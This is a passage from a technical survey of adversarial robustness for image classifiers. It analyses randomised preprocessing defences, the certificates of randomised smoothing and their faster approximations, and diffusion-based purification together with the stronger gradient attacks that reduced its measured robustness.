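for every input $x$ and every random setting $\theta$. The defence then has no effect on clean or adversarial inputs. It can only protect a classifier whose answers vary under the transformations, and that variation also causes mistakes on clean inputs. Designers usually recover the lost accuracy by training the classifier on transformed images and taking a majority vote over many draws, both of which make it more invariant.

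Gao and colleagues worked this out for a classifier whose input is a single number $x$. The two classes, $y=-1$ and $y=+1$, are equally common. Inputs from each class follow a normal distribution with mean $y$ and variance 1, so the best classifier outputs $+1$ when $x$ is positive and $-1$ otherwise. The attacker can change $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$. The defence adds to the input a random number $\theta$ with mean 1 and, in this example, variance 1. The mean is not zero because real transformations tend to shift images as well as scatter them.

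With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and no defence, an input from the class $+1$ is correct if $x>0$ and stays correct under attack if $x>0.5$. By symmetry the other class gives the same probabilities, so

$$\text{clean accuracy}=\Phi(1)=84.1\%,\qquad \text{robust accuracy}=\Phi(0.5)=69.1\%$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 82.2%, the share of correctly classified inputs that survive the attack. Gao and colleagues use "robust accuracy" for this share. Here it is called the survival rate, and robust accuracy remains a share of all inputs.

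The defence changes the distribution that the classifier receives. The noisy inputs have variance 2 and means of 0 and 2, but the classifier still divides them at zero. It therefore gets only half of the class $-1$ right, along with 92.1% of the class $+1$:

$$\text{clean accuracy}=\tfrac12\Big[\Phi(0)+\Phi\big(\tfrac{2}{\sqrt2}\big)\Big]=71.1\%$$

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\tfrac12\Big[\Phi\big(\tfrac{-0.5}{\sqrt2}\big)+\Phi\big(\tfrac{1.5}{\sqrt2}\big)\Big]=60.9\%$$

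Retraining moves the dividing line to 1, midway between the new means. Clean accuracy is then $\Phi(1/\sqrt2)=76.0\%$ and robust accuracy is $\Phi(0.5/\sqrt2)=63.8\%$. A majority vote over enough draws then cancels the remaining noise and restores the original classifier exactly.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Survival rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
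| Noise added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise and retraining | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise, retraining and majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Noise improves the survival rate, and each repair takes away some of the benefit. Robust accuracy gives the opposite ranking, with the undefended classifier ahead of both noisy ones. The noise pushes many inputs of class $-1$ onto the wrong side of the dividing line before any attack, and the survival rate excludes them. Most of the remaining inputs belong to class $+1$, which the noise has moved away from the line. A classifier that always answered $+1$ would have a perfect survival rate but a clean accuracy of 50%.

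Robust accuracy is therefore the relevant measure for a user who needs correct answers, and by that measure the noise never protected this classifier. The survival rate helps separate the effect of an attack from errors that were already there, but it can rise when a defence makes more of those errors. Gao and colleagues similarly attribute the apparent robustness of these defences to the errors that randomness introduces, and contrast it with the robustness from adversarial training.

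### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers the steps between the rows of the table. As the dividing line moves from 0 towards 1, the defended classifier agrees more often with the undefended one, and its survival rate strictly falls. A majority vote lowers it further. The paper's *Appendix* lists the assumptions: the defence only adds a random number, the classifier gains invariance only by moving its dividing line, and voting comes afterwards and uses many votes. The proof also fixes the noise variance at 1 and the budget at $\varepsilon=1$.

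That choice of budget makes the result narrower than it sounds. If the dividing line is at $k$, robust accuracy is

$$\tfrac12\Big[\Phi\big(\tfrac{k-1}{\sqrt2}\big)+\Phi\big(\tfrac{1-k}{\sqrt2}\big)\Big]=\tfrac12$$

for every $k$, because $\Phi(-a)+\Phi(a)=1$. The survival rate is then simply 50% divided by the clean accuracy. It falls during retraining, from 70.4% to 65.8%, only because clean accuracy rises from 71.1% to 76.0%. The attacker defeats no more inputs than before in total. At smaller budgets, as the table shows, retraining even increases the number of inputs that are correct under attack.

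For budgets above 1, the noisy classifiers have higher robust accuracy than the undefended one, but they are all below 50%, so the classifier that always answers $+1$ would beat them.

The model also leaves out an effect that BaRT's designers were counting on, which is that a perturbation fitted to one random draw may fail on another. This can happen with images, but the model's input is a single number, so the attacker always knows whether to raise or lower it, whatever the draw. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a defence that works by misdirecting the attack, and such a defence has to be tested on real images.

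### The trade-off on real images

Gao and colleagues ran such experiments on Imagenette with up to six of BaRT's transformations: noise, two kinds of blur, swirling, colour rounding and random changes to the image's frequencies. They did not have the computing time to test all 25. They started with a network that classified 96.9% of clean test images correctly, and attacked it before and after training it further on transformed images. The defence took a majority vote over 500 draws. The attack was PGD with 200 steps, a budget of 8/255 and no EOT.

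Further training with the six varied transformations brought clean accuracy back above 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. Stopping early was not a good compromise, because robustness dropped sharply before the network recovered most of its accuracy. The result holds whether robustness is measured by survival rate or robust accuracy, because the attack almost always succeeded by the end of training.

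Gaussian noise gave a more mixed result. The *Appendix* reports exact figures for CIFAR-10, where the attack aimed for one chosen label and used 100 steps with 20 draws per step. The noise level is the standard deviation as a fraction of the full brightness range.

| Noise level | Clean accuracy before training on noise | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
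| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

At every noise level, the attack succeeded more often after training, as Gao and colleagues predicted. Before training, the highest noise levels gave perfect protection, but this was worthless because clean accuracy was 10.1%, about what guessing would achieve with ten classes. The results among the trained networks are more favourable to the defence. As the noise gets heavier, attack success falls from 63.1% to 12.3%, while clean accuracy falls by 27 points. Some of this resistance might disappear under a longer attack, given that Sitawarin and colleagues needed over a thousand steps. But training on heavy noise produces a different network from the original, so voting need not restore the old vulnerability as it does in the one-number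 model. Randomised smoothing, which votes over noisy copies, can turn part of this resistance into a guarantee.

### The strength of the noise and its kind

How much a defence changes an image may matter more than the kind of change it makes, even though BaRT relied on using many kinds. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared five changes to the input: uniform noise, Gaussian noise, colour rounding and two forms of compression. They measured the strength of each change by the $L_2$ distance between the original and changed images. When the attacker did not know about the defence, all five restored accuracy from 0% to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, and they worked best at similar strengths. Random changes had no clear advantage over fixed ones.

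This similarity helps the attacker, because a perturbation large enough to withstand one kind of noise will often withstand another, so the attacker need not know which kind the defender uses. Dziedzic and Krishnan designed an attack against Laplace noise, which produces large values more often than Gaussian noise does, and tested the resulting images on other defences. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.5% to 23.8% with Gaussian noise as the defence, and from 93.0% to 23.4% with colour rounding. Images designed against a weak form of compression transferred much less well, leaving 81.2% accuracy with Gaussian noise. None of the five changes moves pixels around, so the comparison does not show how much BaRT gained from swirling and zooming.

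Dziedzic and Krishnan also found that noise gives almost no robustness to adaptive attacks unless the network has trained with it. Gao and colleagues found that such training removes the protection, but the two teams used different measures. Dziedzic and Krishnan counted correct answers among all test images, so a network that noise had reduced to guessing scored badly even before an attack. Gao and colleagues counted successful attacks, which are rare against a network that hardly responds to its input.

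### Ways around the trade-off

Gao and colleagues suggest using randomness to choose between independent ways of solving the same task. For example, a speech system might recognise a keyword from any of several frequency bands and pick the band at random. If the system is accurate on every band and perturbing one does not affect the others, the attacker has to spread the perturbation budget over all of them. The defence would then not depend on confusing the classifier, but it requires a task that can be divided in this way.

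*Dashed Line Defense* contrasts input noise, which can change the predicted label of a benign input, with methods that keep the label and alter only the scores an attacker observes after classification. Altering only the scores avoids the loss of accuracy, but the same adversarial examples still fool the classifier. The altered scores can hinder a black-box attacker who needs them to guide a search, but an attacker with a copy of the model can compute the true scores directly.

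Another option is to replace fresh randomness with a secret. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that attackers can approximate ordinary preprocessing because there are few common choices. It proposes encrypting each 16-byte block of a file with the AES cipher and a secret key before classification. Under full-strength AES, changing one byte scrambles the whole block, so an attacker without the key cannot predict what the classifier will receive. This design might escape the trade-off because a classifier can learn to handle one fixed encryption without becoming predictable to outsiders. The protection depends on keeping the key secret. Gao and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes infer hidden preprocessing from a black-box model's outputs, unless the defender changes it over time.

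## Randomised smoothing and the cost of a guarantee

Gao and colleagues concluded that random preprocessing does not stop white-box attackers, with the exception of randomised smoothing. This method adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. A theorem then gives a certified radius within which no perturbation can change that label. Earlier versions of the theorem underestimated this radius. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the largest radius that can be certified from the copies' labels.

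### From votes to a radius

The base classifier $f$ can be any function that gives an image a label. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give when every pixel value receives its own random change:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

The noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each change, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. Although $g$ is defined using noise, it is deterministic because it depends on probabilities rather than on any particular draw. An attacker who knows $f$ and $\sigma$ therefore knows $g$ completely.

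Suppose $f$ gives label A to a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies of $x$, and an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to $x$. The noisy copies of $x+\delta$ have the same distribution as those of $x$, shifted by $\delta$. If $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the two distributions overlap heavily. Because $f$ always gives the same image the same label, this overlap limits how far the share labelled A can fall below $p_A$.

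To find out how far, Cohen and colleagues looked for the classifier that would lose the most votes while still giving A a share of $p_A$ at $x$. This worst case has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with label A on the near side. Along the direction of $\delta$ the noise is an ordinary normal distribution, so the boundary must lie at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function $\Phi$. Moving the centre towards the boundary by $\|\delta\|_2$ leaves A with a share of

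$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

Label A keeps its majority while this is above one half, which means while

$$\|\delta\|_2<R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

No other classifier loses more votes, so the radius holds for every classifier. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and a $p_A$ of at least 0.99, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. At worst, a perturbation of size 0.5 could lower A's share of the votes to 91%, and one of size 1 could lower it to 63%.

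The linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s from the first section provides a check. The image has a score of +2, and each of the classifier's 10,000 weights is +0.05 or −0.05. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 per pixel gives the score a standard deviation of 2.5, so the score stays positive with probability $\Phi(0.8)$, or 79%, and the certified radius is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The smallest successful attack shifted every pixel by just over 0.004, an $L_2$ distance of just over 0.4. The certified radius therefore equals the distance beyond which an attack can succeed, and it is the same at any other noise level.

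Smoothing measured the robustness of this linear classifier without improving it. Smoothing can make a deep network more robust, because the network's boundary may pass very close to an image in a few directions that random noise rarely takes. An attacker of the original network would look for those directions, but they have little effect on the smoothed network's vote.

### What the guarantee covers

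The theorem assumes nothing about $f$ and does not rely on secrecy. An attacker can use expectation over transformation to compute the gradient of $g$ as accurately as they like and search indefinitely, but no perturbation within the radius can change its label. Adaptive attacks therefore cannot break the guarantee the way they broke random resizing and BaRT. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that $g$ labels correctly with a radius of at least some chosen size. Unlike accuracy measured under an attack, it is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

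The guarantee does not extend beyond the radius. Cohen and colleagues proved that for every larger perturbation, some base classifier with the same vote shares at $x$ would change its label. The network in use may well withstand larger perturbations, but its votes at $x$ are not enough to prove it.

The radius is also small compared with the perturbations used in the earlier attacks. A perturbation with an $L_2$ size of 1 can change one pixel value by the whole range from black to white, or 100 values by 25 of the 255 steps each. But a perturbation at the certified radius of 1.16, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, changes each value by less than one step. The $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used against random resizing allows an $L_2$ size of about 12 on such an image, ten times the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues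 point out that larger images can take heavier noise before their content disappears, which allows larger radii, but this does not close the tenfold gap.

A certificate also guarantees only that a label is stable, not that it is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the certified radius around the adversarial image, so a wrong label can also have a certificate. An operator certifies the image that arrives, which may already be adversarial. If the certified radius is larger than the attacker's assumed budget, the original image lies within that radius and has the same label. If the attacker exceeded that budget, the label may be wrong even though the certificate is valid.

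### Certifying by sampling

For a neural network there is no practical way to compute $p_A$ exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on $p_A$, which has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
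4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\text{bound})$. Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because the votes that selected the candidate would tend to overstate its share. The 0.1% error rate applies to each image, however unusual, because the only randomness is the noise the algorithm adds.

The number of votes limits the radius even when they all agree. If $p_A$ were $\alpha^{1/n}$, then $n$ votes would be unanimous with probability $\alpha$, so $n$ unanimous votes cannot rule out a $p_A$ that low at an error rate of $\alpha$. The largest possible radius is therefore

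$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big)$$

The table gives this limit at an error rate of 0.001, along with the radius for an image on which 99% of the votes agree.

| Votes | Radius if all votes agree | Radius if 99% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 1.35σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.98σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 2.21σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 2.29σ |

With unlimited votes, the second image's radius would reach 2.33σ, so a thousand votes are enough to certify most of it. The last 90,000 votes mainly increase the radius for images that the network almost never misclassifies under noise.

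### Time, accuracy and training

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card from 2018. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying the usual 50,000 test photographs would take more than 1,500 hours on that card. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 of them.

Predicting a label without certifying a radius takes much less computation. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure classifies a smaller number of noisy copies and returns the leading label if its lead is too large to be due to chance. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph and was right 65% of the time at a noise level of 0.25. It abstained on 12% of the photographs with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An operator can therefore certify a set of test images in advance, then predict without certifying once the system is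 running. The smoothed classifier is equally robust either way, but the operator no longer knows which incoming images have a large enough radius. Prediction with 100 copies also takes 100 times as much computation as one ordinary classification.

An attacker can also try to make the procedure abstain. With two competing labels, it returns an answer from 100 votes only if at least 67 agree. In the earlier example with a radius of 1.16, a perturbation of size 1.04 could lower the top label's share to 60%. The smoothed classifier's label would stay the same, but the procedure would abstain about nine times out of ten.

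Noise also reduces accuracy. Raff's team reported 76% accuracy on ImageNet for an ordinary ResNet-50, the same kind of network that Cohen and colleagues used as their base classifier.

| Certified $L_2$ radius | Noise level | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

(The paper also lists a certified accuracy of 19% at a radius of 2.0, with noise of 0.5. That noise level must be a misprint, because 100,000 votes cap the radius there at 1.91.)

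These figures depend on training the base network on noisy images, because otherwise its labels under heavy noise are mostly guesses. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) found that, at a noise level of 0.5, sampling gave a correct label and a positive radius to 56.5% of ImageNet images when the network had been trained on noise, and to 0.4% when it had not. An operator who wants to add smoothing to somebody else's model therefore also needs a denoiser between the noise and the classifier, which random resizing does not require.

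### Calculating the votes

The most cautious way to save time is to stop sampling when further votes would make little difference. Václav Voráček's 2024 method does this. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, it cut the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds, with almost the same certified accuracy. Other methods from 2026 save far more time, but they change what the certificate guarantees.

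Lin and colleagues' method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (LBS), replaces the noisy votes with a calculation. It runs the image through the network once, without noise, and computes how quickly the network's internal features change with each pixel. It then treats the network as linear around that image. In a linear network, Gaussian noise in the pixels becomes Gaussian noise in the label scores, and a formula gives its mean and spread. LBS also allows for some uncertainty in the weights of the last layer.

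A further approximation, the Laplace bridge, turns this distribution of scores into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one. LBS draws 100,000 such lists and counts how often the predicted label has the highest probability. It uses this count in place of the votes to compute a confidence bound and a radius. Drawing a list of ten numbers takes far less computation than running a network, so the speedup is largest on weak hardware. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, the time for one CIFAR-10 image fell from 690.9 seconds to 1.4, a 494-fold speedup. On a Jetson Orin Nano, which has a small graphics processor, it was about 30-fold. ImageNet images still took 10.8 seconds each on data-centre hardware.

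LBS also reports much higher certified accuracy than sampling, which is a reason to doubt it. The figures below are for a noise level of 0.5.

| Method | CIFAR-10, radius 0 | CIFAR-10, radius 1 | ImageNet, radius 0 | ImageNet, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, no training on noise | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Sampling, with training on noise | 63.4% | 21.8% | 56.5% | 34.6% |
| LBS, no training on noise | 85.4% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 46.5% |

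Sampling measures the smoothed classifier directly, and 100,000 votes are enough to estimate $p_A$ to within about half a percentage point. For the CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, the correct label won a clear majority on only 8.4% of images, but LBS certified such a majority on 85.4% for a network trained the same way. If the two rows describe the same network, most of the LBS certificates are false as claims about the smoothed classifier. The stated error rate of 0.1% accounts only for chance in the draws from the Dirichlet distribution, not for a difference between that distribution and the real votes.

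The likely cause is the linear approximation, which Lin and colleagues justify only for small noise. Noise of 0.5 per value has a typical $L_2$ length of about 28 on a CIFAR-10 image and 194 on an ImageNet image, and a deep network is far from linear over such distances. Their theorem on the method's accuracy covers only the conversion to a Dirichlet distribution and also assumes that the scores vary little. They also found that training on noise slightly lowered the certified accuracy of LBS, although it greatly improves the smoothed classifier that LBS is meant to describe.

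LBS labels an image with a single pass through an ordinarily trained network, which white-box attacks can usually defeat. Attacking the certified images within their stated radii would test the certificates directly, since one successful attack would disprove a certificate. Lin and colleagues evaluated certified accuracy and running time, but not resistance to attack. Without such a test, the 494-fold speedup is for computing an estimate rather than a proof.

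### Predicting the votes

RRISE, the method from Park and colleagues, does most of the sampling before deployment. For each training image, it classifies 10,000 noisy copies and records the share assigned to each label. It then trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict those shares from the clean image in a single pass. In the main experiments, the surrogate is a copy of the base classifier with only the final part retrained.

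The surrogate may be overconfident, so RRISE measures its errors on a separate set of calibration images. For each image, it takes the surrogate's predicted vote share and subtracts a lower bound estimated by sampling. It then chooses an offset at least as large as a set proportion of these differences. This technique, conformal calibration, needs no assumptions about how the surrogate works. For example, if the surrogate predicts a share of 0.97 and the offset is 0.05, RRISE uses 0.92, which gives a radius of 0.35 at a noise level of 0.25.

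Park and colleagues compared RRISE with sampling 10,000 votes per image on four collections of small images. The table shows the share of images with a correct label and a positive radius.

| Image collection | Sampling | RRISE |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 87.63% | 87.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.88% | 70.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.75% | 33.91% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 27.98% | 27.43% |

The largest gap is 0.84 points, with one pass through a network instead of 10,000. For images with borderline vote shares, the average radius also matched to two decimal places. However, these results allow a failure rate of 25% for both methods, compared with 0.1% in Cohen and colleagues' experiments. The lower bound on the vote share may therefore be too high for up to a quarter of images. The labels for those images may still be correct, but a 25% failure rate is a weak basis for a safety guarantee. Park and colleagues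 also tried failure rates down to 1%, and note that stricter calibration increases the offset and can shrink the radii.

Preparing the training data took between 500 million and a billion passes through the base network. RRISE saves that many passes after 50,000 to 100,000 inputs when the alternative is a fixed 10,000 votes per input. Compared with methods that adjust the number of votes to each image, it takes between about 165,000 and 425,000 inputs. A busy service would process that many inputs quickly, but it would have to repeat the preparation whenever it changed the model or the noise level.

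### A guarantee on average

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, accept some false certificates in exchange for speed. Their proxy certificate, ProxC, certifies an image if the network's score for the label is above a threshold after one random draw of noise. A certificate is false if a perturbation has changed the label. The method keeps the average rate of false certificates at or below a chosen level, 5% in the experiments.

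To set the threshold, the operator collects a few hundred unlabelled clean images and runs the expensive sampling certificate on each. Only images that fail this certificate can lead to false approvals, so the operator chooses the lowest threshold at which ProxC rarely approves them. The threshold must also hold up when an attacker perturbs the image. Because ProxC adds noise before it scores an image, the argument behind Cohen and colleagues' radius limits how much a perturbation of size $r$ can raise the chance of approval. To keep the rate under attack below 5%, the rate on clean images must be at most

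$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(0.05)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\Big)$$

The table compares ProxC with sampling for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at a noise level of 0.5.

| Radius | Allowed rate on clean images | Certified by sampling | Approved by ProxC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 2.7% | 70.1% | 56.1% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 64.9% | 46.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.41% | 54.7% | 29.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.08% | 45.5% | none reported |

The allowed rate falls so quickly that calibration becomes impossible. The method counts one extra error as a precaution, so 500 calibration images cannot establish a rate below 1 in 501, or 0.2%. At a radius of 0.75, ProxC would have to reject everything, which probably explains the missing result. A variant that samples more heavily during calibration can certify some images at that radius.

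Approval takes one pass through the network, but the label still comes from a vote over 50 noisy copies. The total is 51 passes, 39 times fewer than the 2,000 that the sampling certificate uses in this comparison. The operator can recover the lost coverage at a radius of 0.14 by sending every image that ProxC rejects to the sampling certificate, but this lowers the reduction from 39-fold to 2.4-fold.

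The 5% limit on false approvals is a share of all inputs, not of approved ones. With 56% of images approved, up to 9% of approvals could be false without breaking the guarantee. The measured rate at a radius of 0.14 was lower, at 2.3% of all inputs.

### When the attacker chooses the input

Conformal methods assume that calibration and deployment images are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and their order doesn't help tell them apart. Cohen and colleagues' sampling doesn't need this assumption. The difference matters most when a service accepts inputs from parties the operator does not control.

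RRISE assumes that the image it receives comes from the same source as the calibration images. An adversarial image does not, because an attacker has altered it to produce a particular result. The surrogate is an ordinary neural network that classifies the image in one pass without noise, so the attacker can use its gradients to look for a confident wrong answer. Even if the clean image had a valid certificate, that certificate applied to the smoothed classifier, and the service returns the surrogate's label. Park and colleagues recommend monitoring and recalibration when the inputs change. This helps with a new camera or a change of season, but an attacker can adapt to each new calibration. RRISE is therefore better suited to estimating the robustness of trusted images than to defending against adversarial ones.

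ProxC makes the weaker assumption that the clean image behind each input resembles the calibration images. The attacker may perturb that image in any way within the radius. This assumption is reasonable for a fixed camera if an attacker can alter its images slightly but cannot choose the scene. It fails when strangers upload their own photographs. If ProxC would falsely approve attacks on one photograph in twenty, an attacker who finds such photographs can send only those. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the attacker must not control the distribution of clean images, and that the error rate for a particular class can exceed 5%. Sending rejected images to the sampling certificate does not solve this, because a falsely approved image never reaches it.

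Any certificate with a random error is vulnerable to repeated attempts. With a sampling-based certificate, each attempt has at most a 0.1% chance of producing a false certificate, so an attacker might need a thousand attempts or more. ProxC doesn't bound this chance for an individual image, and a single favourable draw of noise is enough for approval.

The suggested uses for ProxC, such as auditing large datasets and monitoring robustness, can mostly tolerate some errors. A service that needs a guarantee for every input in a single pass can instead use a network built so that its output cannot change quickly with its input. Zargarbashi and colleagues list LipNeXt, a 2026 network of this type, with a certified accuracy of 41.2% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14. At the same radius, with a ResNet-50, sampling reached 56.1% and ProxC 48.5%. LipNeXt's guarantee doesn't depend on where the image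 came from, but the operator has to replace the model instead of adding a step in front of it.

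## Adding noise and removing it with a diffusion model

Randomised smoothing needs a denoiser when the classifier has not trained on noisy images. Diffusion purification also adds noise and removes it, but it usually classifies a single restored image and gives no guarantee. It removes the noise with a diffusion model, a generative model that makes images by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure. DiffPure adds enough noise to the incoming image to obscure an adversarial perturbation, removes the noise with the diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The operator can use an existing diffusion model and classifier without retraining either.

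### How much noise to add

In a diffusion model, time $t$ runs from 0, the original image, to 1, which is almost pure noise. DiffPure goes only as far as a small value $t^*$, where the noisy image is

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

Here $x_a$ is the incoming image, which may be adversarial. The factor $\alpha(t)=e^{-\int_0^t\beta(s)\,ds}$ falls from 1 towards 0, so the image fades as the noise grows, and $\beta$ controls how quickly this happens. With the usual schedule, $\alpha(0.1)$ is about 0.90. The image then keeps 95% of its contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 on these models' pixel scale of −1 to 1. Relative to the faded image, that is about 17% of the full brightness range, more than five times the 8/255 that an attacker is typically allowed to add to a pixel.

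The noise hides the perturbation but does not erase it. Its benefit is that noisy adversarial images become harder to tell apart from noisy clean ones. Nie and colleagues proved that the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, can only fall as $t$ grows. The diffusion model then works back to $t=0$ in small steps of size $\Delta$:

$$\hat x(t-\Delta)=\hat x(t)+\tfrac12\beta(t)\big[\hat x(t)+2s_\theta(\hat x(t),t)\big]\Delta+\sqrt{\beta(t)\Delta}\;z$$

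The network $s_\theta$ estimates the score, which is the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable. Moving in that direction removes noise, the term in $\hat x(t)$ restores the contrast, and $z$ is a small amount of fresh noise. With steps of 0.001, a $t^*$ of 0.1 takes 100 runs of the network.

If $t^*$ is too low, the perturbation survives, but if it is too high, the noise also hides the features that identify the object, and the model replaces them with plausible but invented ones. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) shows an image of an aeroplane that lost a wing during purification. On CIFAR-10, raising $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered DiffPure's clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0%, but raised its accuracy under one attack from 77.4% to 81.4%.

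According to *LightPure* (2024), purifiers usually need 7.5% to 15% of the full diffusion, depending on the dataset. The best noise level also depends on the attack, which the operator does not know in advance. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) therefore sets the level separately for each image, based on the size of its estimated score.

### The original results

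Nie and colleagues attacked DiffPure with AutoAttack, averaging gradients over 20 random draws, on 512 test images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 70.64%, compared with 65.24% for the best comparable adversarially trained network that used no extra data. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, a ResNet-50 behind DiffPure reached 40.93%, compared with 37.89% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50.

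DiffPure also seemed to handle unfamiliar attacks better. Under StAdv, an attack that warps the image slightly instead of changing pixel values directly, DiffPure kept 55.0% accuracy, while a network trained against $L_\infty$ attacks kept 4.8%. These results made purification look like a serious alternative to adversarial training, but they depended on how well the attacker could compute a gradient through 100 or more denoising steps.

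### Why early tests overstated robustness

To compute a gradient, software normally stores the intermediate values of every denoising step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that five denoising steps of a 2 GB model can take up to 25 GB of memory. At that rate, 100 steps would take several hundred gigabytes, far more than a single graphics card has.

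Researchers first tried to avoid the problem with approximations. Some used BPDA to compute gradients as if the purifier changed nothing. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this works fairly well against blurring and JPEG compression, which barely change clean images, but poorly against diffusion purifiers, which change even clean images substantially.

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation and needs no more memory for 100 steps than for one. The method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. When they tested it on a one-dimensional Gaussian example with a known answer, the results matched closely for small steps, but this was weak evidence that it would be accurate for a large neural network.

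In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) replaced the long denoising process with a surrogate that removes the same amount of noise in few enough steps for ordinary gradient computation. They used the surrogate's gradients to create adversarial images, then tested them on DiffPure. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The AutoAttack figure with adjoint gradients is the original result.

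| Attack | Adjoint gradients | Surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 70.64% | 63.60% |
| PGD with EOT | 74.38% | 46.84% |

Better gradients lowered DiffPure's accuracy under PGD by 27.5 points. Accuracy was then 16.8 points lower under PGD than under AutoAttack, so testing only with AutoAttack, the standard suite, would have missed much of the weakness. Under BPDA, accuracy had been 81.45%. GDMP, a related purifier that steers the denoising towards the input image, fell from 75.59% accuracy under BPDA to 24.06% under PGD. *DiffAttack* (2023) used a different attack and reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%, almost the same as PGD with the better gradients.

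Gradient checkpointing computes the exact gradient. It saves memory by storing only the image between steps and recomputing each step's internal values when needed, which takes more time. But in *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found mistakes in early versions. For example, rounding in a widely used library could make the recomputed steps use slightly different diffusion times from the original ones. Earlier tests also averaged too few random draws. With these problems fixed, ten attack steps lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05%, close to what Lee and Kim had achieved with 200 steps.

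Leaving out part of the gradient can make a defence look more robust than computing it inaccurately does. MimicDiffusion, a later purifier, generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Its designers reported over 92% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The guidance is itself a gradient, so the attacker has to differentiate it a second time, which standard software does not do by default. When Kassis and colleagues included this step, accuracy fell to between 25% and 28%, even with a majority vote over 128 purified copies.

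### When one draw is not enough

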